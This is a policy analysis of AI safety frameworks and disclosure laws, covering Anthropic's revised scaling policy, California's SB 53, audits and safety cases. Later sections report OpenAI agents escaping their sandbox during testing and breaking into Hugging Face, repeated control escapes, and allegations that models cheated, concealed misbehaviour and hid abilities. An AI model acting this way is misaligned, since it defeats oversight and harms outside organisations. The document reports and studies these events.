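A pause by one company might not persuade others of the danger. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks a company that paused there would look as if it were crying wolf.

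Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement resembles Haddon-Cave's criticism of the Nimrod safety case. In both, people had a reason to reach a comfortable conclusion and then write a document to support it. Karnofsky says that a Risk Report is meant only to describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is", so its writers should find it easier to be honest. But an honest report may then have no consequences. An outside body could weaken this trade-off by deciding, in place of the company, whether the findings required a pause. Anthropic recommends something like this for the industry, with third parties deciding whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough.

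In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assessed the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying the policy. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They also welcome the Risk Reports' coverage of some models that Anthropic uses only internally. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

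They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and might have led regulators to step in. They don't think Anthropic would face the same reaction if it published a Risk Report that described the danger as unacceptable and justified release anyway. Anthropic also used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors fell short, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

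Williams and Freund add that the new system relies largely on self-reporting, so Anthropic is "grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. This would directly address the problem in the 100-day example, because a company that reserves staff for repairs cannot use the same people to write reports.

Other critics object mainly to the broken expectation. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, one says that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The critic had also told employees that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and says they dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression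 that the policy was a binding commitment.

Karnofsky believes that the old policy drove Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The critic also disputes this, estimating that somebody could still get past the safeguards of basically any model with about ten hours' work, but admits to having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject. If Karnofsky is right, a strict commitment can lead to real mitigation when its target is achievable, which is a reason to write better commitments as well as fewer.

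### What has happened since version 3.0

Anthropic published its first Risk Report and Roadmap along with the new policy. Part of the Risk Report explains how the company weighs risk reduction against its business needs. Karnofsky, who endorses that part, thinks a company that gave business needs almost no weight would become uncompetitive, and that other developers would not copy its safeguards. He did not think Anthropic had yet gone ahead with any high-risk system.

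According to Karnofsky, external review of Anthropic's first report was already under way in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had run only a partial trial of such reviews, covering one of its four types of threat. He explains that a reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise the company in public, and that Anthropic would find it hard to reply without revealing secrets. It was also hard to find reviewers with no ties to Anthropic's staff, who often share social circles with safety researchers and may donate to their organisations.

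Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may publish their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risks, but Anthropic does not have to follow their recommendations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous.

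Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) went a little further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the policy did not require a pause. This is weaker than the old commitment, because the company could strongly consider pausing and still decide against it.

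Some changes improved the reporting. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists, and the company aims to give a brief reason for it. Employees' access narrowed, though. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of that staff.

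The threshold for a highly capable model also became more detailed. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed it if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. This threshold is so high that a seriously dangerous model could fall below it. Such a model would then get an external review only if the Trust requested one or the company chose to have one.

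Anthropic announced in its log in April 2026 that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals. It had launched several ambitious research projects on security and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may lead to better protection, but the projects had only begun and the report only described possible changes. A critic who suspects that reporting is replacing mitigation would want to know how many of the report's proposals the company later adopted.

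In its log, which runs to May 2026, Anthropic attributes none of the policy changes to a finding in a Risk Report or an external review. For example, the April clarifications came from readers' comments on the new text. This is weak evidence that the reports have had little effect, because the log mainly records revisions to the policy and Anthropic could have fixed a problem without mentioning it there.

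### Telling substitution from coincidence

Anthropic changed its commitments and its reporting at the same time, so the order of events cannot show whether one replaced the other. Karnofsky's reasons for dropping the pause commitment had little to do with the new reports. He thought the commitment was harmful in itself, and he says that Risk Reports conflicted less with the old policy than the Roadmap did. By his account, Anthropic had good reason to drop the commitment even without plans for Risk Reports.

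Some of the policy's readers may still have accepted reporting as a substitute for mitigation. Williams and Freund write that the Risk Reports help to compensate for the loss of the pause commitment, and the reports were part of the reason they came to view the change more favourably. If other critics also softened, Anthropic may have faced less pressure to keep the commitment than it would have without the reports. Replacing the commitment with reports could still be worthwhile if the reports lead to more mitigation than the commitment would have.

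The records of the decision would provide more direct evidence. They would show substitution if managers had rejected a safeguard on the grounds that the next Risk Report would disclose the danger, but not if they had rejected it because of its cost and the report only mentioned the decision afterwards.

A fair test would need some teams that do not report. A company with 40 similar product teams could choose 20 at random to publish risk reports for six months and count the repairs made by all 40. Outside testers who did not know which teams had published reports would then look for faults in every product, including faults that the reports did not cover. If the reporting teams made fewer repairs and had less safe products than the others, reporting would have displaced mitigation. If both groups did equally little, abolishing the reports would not solve the company's inaction.

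The company could also give half of the reporting teams enough extra staff to write the reports. If only the teams without extra staff fell behind on repairs, lack of time would be the cause, and more people or shorter reports should help. If the teams with extra staff fell behind as well, the more likely explanation would be that people felt a published risk no longer needed fixing.

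## Laws and policies that tie reports to further duties

A law can attach a duty to a report, so that a company cannot publish a risk and then ignore it. Suppose a law requires the pharmacy chain to publish its assessment of the chatbot. The law might require only that, or it might also fine the chain for breaking any promise in the document, require an independent pharmacist to repeat the tests, or keep the chatbot offline until the chain has shown that the chatbot is safe. All four approaches exist for AI, at least as proposals.

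| What follows from a report | Example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Risk cards and voluntary model cards | Common practice |
| A duty to keep one's published word | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Outside verification | Illinois SB 315 | Passed, with independent audits from 2028 |
| A bar on proceeding until the developer shows that it is safe | OpenAI's call for compulsory safety cases | Proposed in September 2026 |

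### What California's SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of parents,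 one at a time, would fall outside this definition, as would most of the harms on the 2023 risk cards.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By release |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large developers | The public | By release |
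| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A system card can serve as the public report on a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

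The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations and using outside testers. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require any particular safeguard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that developers only have to state whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

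A large developer must also comply with the framework it has written. The state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks that framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about its risks. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one could break the reporting rules without facing this fine.

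The law can therefore treat two companies differently for doing the same thing. Suppose one promises that outsiders will test every model before release, while another promises only to consider outside testing. Both then release equally dangerous models without outside testing. The first company could owe $1 million and the second would owe nothing, which gives both a reason to promise less in the future.

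A company can also weaken its promises later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The justification may embarrass the company, but this law gives the state no power to reject it.

It may also be hard to find out whether a company has kept its commitments. ARI points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the Attorney General has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the office's own suspicions. The law does protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

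### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, an outside group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The company had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards at the High level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

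OpenAI had other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* says the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against customers who misuse the model, but the Midas Project was asking about protection against the model itself misbehaving, which could happen even when the customer is honest.

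OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and was relying on tests it hoped were good substitutes.

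The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release. Calvin has a good point about the procedure, because SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework, but OpenAI instead put its interpretation of the framework in the system card for the model it was releasing.

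Whether OpenAI's interpretation excuses it might depend on the charge. A false statement isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception doesn't cover a company's failure to comply with its framework, so an honest misreading might excuse OpenAI's statements about its safeguards but not its failure to have them. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant.

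No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed by mid-November 2026. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The complaint is good evidence that public documents help outsiders hold a company to its commitments, because the Midas Project could compare the published rating with the published framework. It does not show that the comparison made anyone safer. OpenAI defended its decision and, so far as the public record shows, faced no penalty. The escape of other OpenAI models five months later makes the missing safeguard harder to dismiss as a technicality, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

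### How little a framework can promise

Even perfect enforcement would achieve little if a company's framework contained only weak commitments. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

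Nearly all the frameworks had the same gaps. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities that would make them pause development, or have a systematic way to look for unknown risks. SaferAI's researchers chose the criteria, and people could reasonably disagree about how much each should count. Some companies may also do more in practice than they put in writing, but SB 53 can hold a company only to the practices in its framework, not to good ones the framework leaves out.

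A numerical limit does not guarantee a strong commitment either. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's work, describes an unusually precise rule at xAI, the developer of Grok. The company's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release could not have violated it. A company that wrote the same rule today could face a penalty for breaking it, or could avoid the penalty by limiting the rule to general-purpose chatbots.

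A company may also be able to choose which of its promises the law covers. Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. By her account, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic could therefore abandon its pause commitment in February 2026 without changing the document that California could enforce.

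The law partly covers the voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk. The state could sue if Anthropic knowingly described a nonexistent safeguard in one of its Risk Reports, but probably not if Anthropic honestly reported that it was dropping a safeguard.

It can be hard to establish whether a company has broken a promise, as Google's case shows. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that additional tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro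 with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode was already running on 3.1 Pro. She may be right, but an outsider cannot prove it from the timing. Someone with access to Google's records could settle the question quickly.

### Reports that a regulator or auditor checks

In the European Union, a regulator receives more documentation. Developers can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's.

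Under this chapter, a developer writes a framework and sends a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Signatories also promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable, but they set the criteria and apply them to their own models. The AI Office can ask for more information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines under the Act. Gallagher groups the Code with laws that leave the content of the frameworks and the checking to companies. She is largely right about the content, but the AI Office can do some checking of its own because it receives the full report and can demand more information.

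Sending the main report to a regulator instead of publishing it makes it harder for outsiders to find problems. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because both relevant documents were public. If the evidence had been only in a confidential report, it would have been up to the AI Office to notice the discrepancy, and the public might never have learned whether it did. Europe's approach works better than publication when the evidence is too sensitive to release, but not when an independent critic could have spotted the problem without seeing any secrets.

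Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. California dropped an audit requirement from its own bill that would have started in 2030. In Congress, some legislators have proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

The fullest case for such audits comes from *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors. Brundage once ran policy research at OpenAI and now leads an institute that promotes independent verification. The paper argues that public transparency cannot let outsiders confirm all of companies' claims, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. It proposes giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can check whether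 a company's claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's conduct, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a two-week review as proof that its whole operation was safe.

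An auditor might have resolved much of the dispute over Google's Deep Think by finding out which model Deep Think ran on. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have confirmed which safeguards were running and examined OpenAI's tests for autonomy, but could not have settled what the Preparedness Framework meant without being given the authority to interpret it.

Gallagher is less optimistic about audits on their own. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow. She compares AI with accounting, where companies do not choose the standards their auditors apply. A private non-profit board of experts writes those standards under the supervision of a federal regulator.

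The comparison with financial auditing is helpful, but accountants have had much longer to agree on how to measure profit than AI researchers have had to agree on how to measure autonomy. An audit can reliably catch false claims about what a company did, but until there are better standards, it will be less reliable at judging whether the company did enough.

### A safety case before work continues

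In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing frontier training runs. Under SB 53, a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can publish a summary of that uncertainty and go ahead. Under OpenAI's proposal, it would have to stop unless it could make a convincing safety case.

The difference matters most in Karnofsky's grey zone, where a company cannot show whether the risk is low or high. A rule that requires proof of safety would make such a company wait or find stronger evidence, even if its model later proved harmless. That could seriously harm both the developer and people who might have benefited from the model.

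Requiring a safety case during training would also catch dangers that a requirement at release would miss. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and one of the models involved had not been released publicly, so a safety case at release would have come too late for that model.

How well a safety case requirement worked would depend largely on who judged the argument. A developer that approved its own safety case would be in nearly the same position as one that writes its own framework. The Nimrod safety case was also a formal requirement, and the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An outside judge would need enough technical knowledge to find the weak step in an argument and enough authority to halt an expensive training run.

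Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its competitors as well as itself, which is a reason to read the details closely. But a pause is also much easier to accept if rivals have to stop too.

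### The argument for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 want a government to learn how developers manage risk before it decides what to require of them, because of the evidence dilemma. In the statute, California's legislators found that some companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was inconsistent and insufficient. They also wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", so they evidently did not think disclosure alone would be enough.

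Singer and colleagues add a practical reason. Even a light law requires officials to decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be, and which incident reports need urgent attention. A stricter law would raise the same questions, and mistakes would matter more. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to answer some of these questions.

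Dean Ball, one of the Carnegie report's advisers, has argued that the lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because technologists can adapt their methods faster than legislators can amend a law. This is plausible for technical details. If California had specified a test for hacking ability in 2025, the test might already be useless. The argument is less persuasive as a defence of letting companies decide how many deaths they are prepared to risk, because that is a question of values, which technologists have no special claim to answer.

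Audits are another reason to begin with reports, because an auditor can verify a company's claims only after the company has made them. Preferably, those claims are specific enough to check. An auditor can check whether a company tested every model for the number of hours stated in its framework, but can check little if the framework only commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards. Disclosure rules can therefore prepare for audits if they require companies to be specific. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets companies choose how specific to be.

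None of these reasons requires governments to finish one stage before starting the next. Illinois law requires audits starting in 2028, which gives companies and auditors time to prepare and means the legislature does not have to debate again whether to require them.

### What California left out

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* argues that disclosure does not adequately address catastrophic risk. It rates the act, SB 53, on ten principles and finds that it fully meets none of them. The law's highest ratings are partial ones, for security, transparency and cooperation. Safety and accountability are rated only "vague" because the law does not prohibit any deployment or require independent audits. The analysis adds that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have scored higher on both.

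The ratings are too harsh. They come from Stanford's general framework for AI, which covers matters that SB 53 was not meant to regulate. For example, the law scores zero on data stewardship, partly because it does not address where training data comes from, but another California law already requires developers to publish documentation of the data used in their generative AI systems. The analysis also describes SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose only their intentions, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments' results and can face penalties for violating their own frameworks.

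Its main complaint is still correct, because a developer could find a serious danger, summarise it accurately, follow a permissive framework and release the model without breaking this law.

The history of the bill makes the complaint more serious, because legislators removed several stronger duties from it. A section on independent audits was still there in August 2025, as an outline of the bill by Stanford Law School (2025) shows. By September 11, it had gone. The Assembly committee listed this among many changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also:

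- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- made assessments of internally used models confidential;
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that had actually caused harm.

A supporter could say that these concessions got the bill signed. The committee's list of opponents partly supports this, because several industry groups still opposed the bill or wanted more amendments. After the veto of SB 1047, the realistic alternative may have been no law. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

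The lack of audits probably matters more than the smaller penalty. Gallagher notes that OpenAI was worth $730 billion, so even a $10 million penalty would be trivial. But the Attorney General might have learned from an audit that there was a violation to penalise.

### The incident that the law missed

The intrusion into Hugging Face showed the effect of two of those cuts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the intrusion. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm, and the agents had caused none of these. The models' behaviour had become dangerous during internal work, and the law also keeps risk assessments of such work out of public view.

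The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording seems narrower. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability. The state might have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

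OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of the incident worked fairly well because Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and published its own account. But this case does not show how many escapes other developers have kept to themselves. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had better controls, poorer monitoring or less willingness to disclose failures. CNA later reported that companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

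In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened, and The Next Web described it as the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would close the gap that OpenAI's own agents had exposed, but the definition is narrow and would leave out an agent that damaged another company's systems without reaching confidential information.

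OpenAI had been less enthusiastic the year before, when it warned Newsom in a letter against imposing larger companies' compliance burdens on smaller ones, according to Fortune (2026). It supported SB 53 only after he had signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's later account of that support "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

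### Has disclosure led to stronger duties?

Governor Newsom described California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois have since passed laws inspired by it. The Next Web reports that both laws carry stronger requirements and that OpenAI has backed them. A state that copies another's disclosure rules can add audits without designing the rest of the law from scratch.

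This does not show that the evidence disclosed under SB 53 persuaded anyone. Both states passed their laws before California's Office of Emergency Services had published any summary of incident reports, and the first will appear in 2027 at the earliest. Their legislators could read the companies' public frameworks and system cards, but could not have learned from the incidents California collected. So far, SB 53's text seems to have been more influential than the information disclosed under it.

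California's built-in review may not lead to stronger duties either. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers. Although it could advise the state to cover more companies, it has no instruction to consider whether they should face audits or a limit on acceptable risk.

Since the Hugging Face incident, Newsom has nevertheless signed two bills intended to strengthen safeguards and an executive order to speed up AI oversight, including research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. These measures followed months of alarming news about AI agents, much of which the companies had published themselves. Publication probably helped, but most of the pressure seems to have come from a break-in rather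 than a routine risk report.

Disclosure has arguably also taken the place of stronger duties. California's legislators gave up audits and larger penalties but kept the reports. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification, as Gallagher points out. If Congress adopted SB 53 as a national standard that states could not exceed, disclosure could not serve as a first step toward stronger state laws, and the audits in Illinois might never begin.

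Legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 in response to opposition, and there is no clear sign that they thought reports had made audits unnecessary. The bill might have failed with that requirement in it. To show that disclosure took the place of audits, a critic would need evidence that legislators would have required audits if disclosure had not been available as an alternative.

California has turned to older laws. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its cybersecurity incidents. On November 16, he sued the company. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for creating a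 public nuisance.

OpenAI had told Bonta's office that agents slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests, according to International Business Times UK's summary of the complaint. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. But Bonta's office said OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Unlike readers of a system card, an investigator can press a company for such details.

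The lawsuit also makes OpenAI's published promises legally important apart from SB 53. Bonta claims that the company's safety assurances were deceptive because it was developing models that cheated, concealed their misbehaviour and attacked other organisations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If Bonta wins, companies may make their safety documents either more honest or vaguer.

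Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a single defendant would owe $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. He is also asking for any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order requiring OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. SB 53 provides for fines when a developer violates its reporting duties or its own framework, but not for such an order. No court has yet ruled on the claims.
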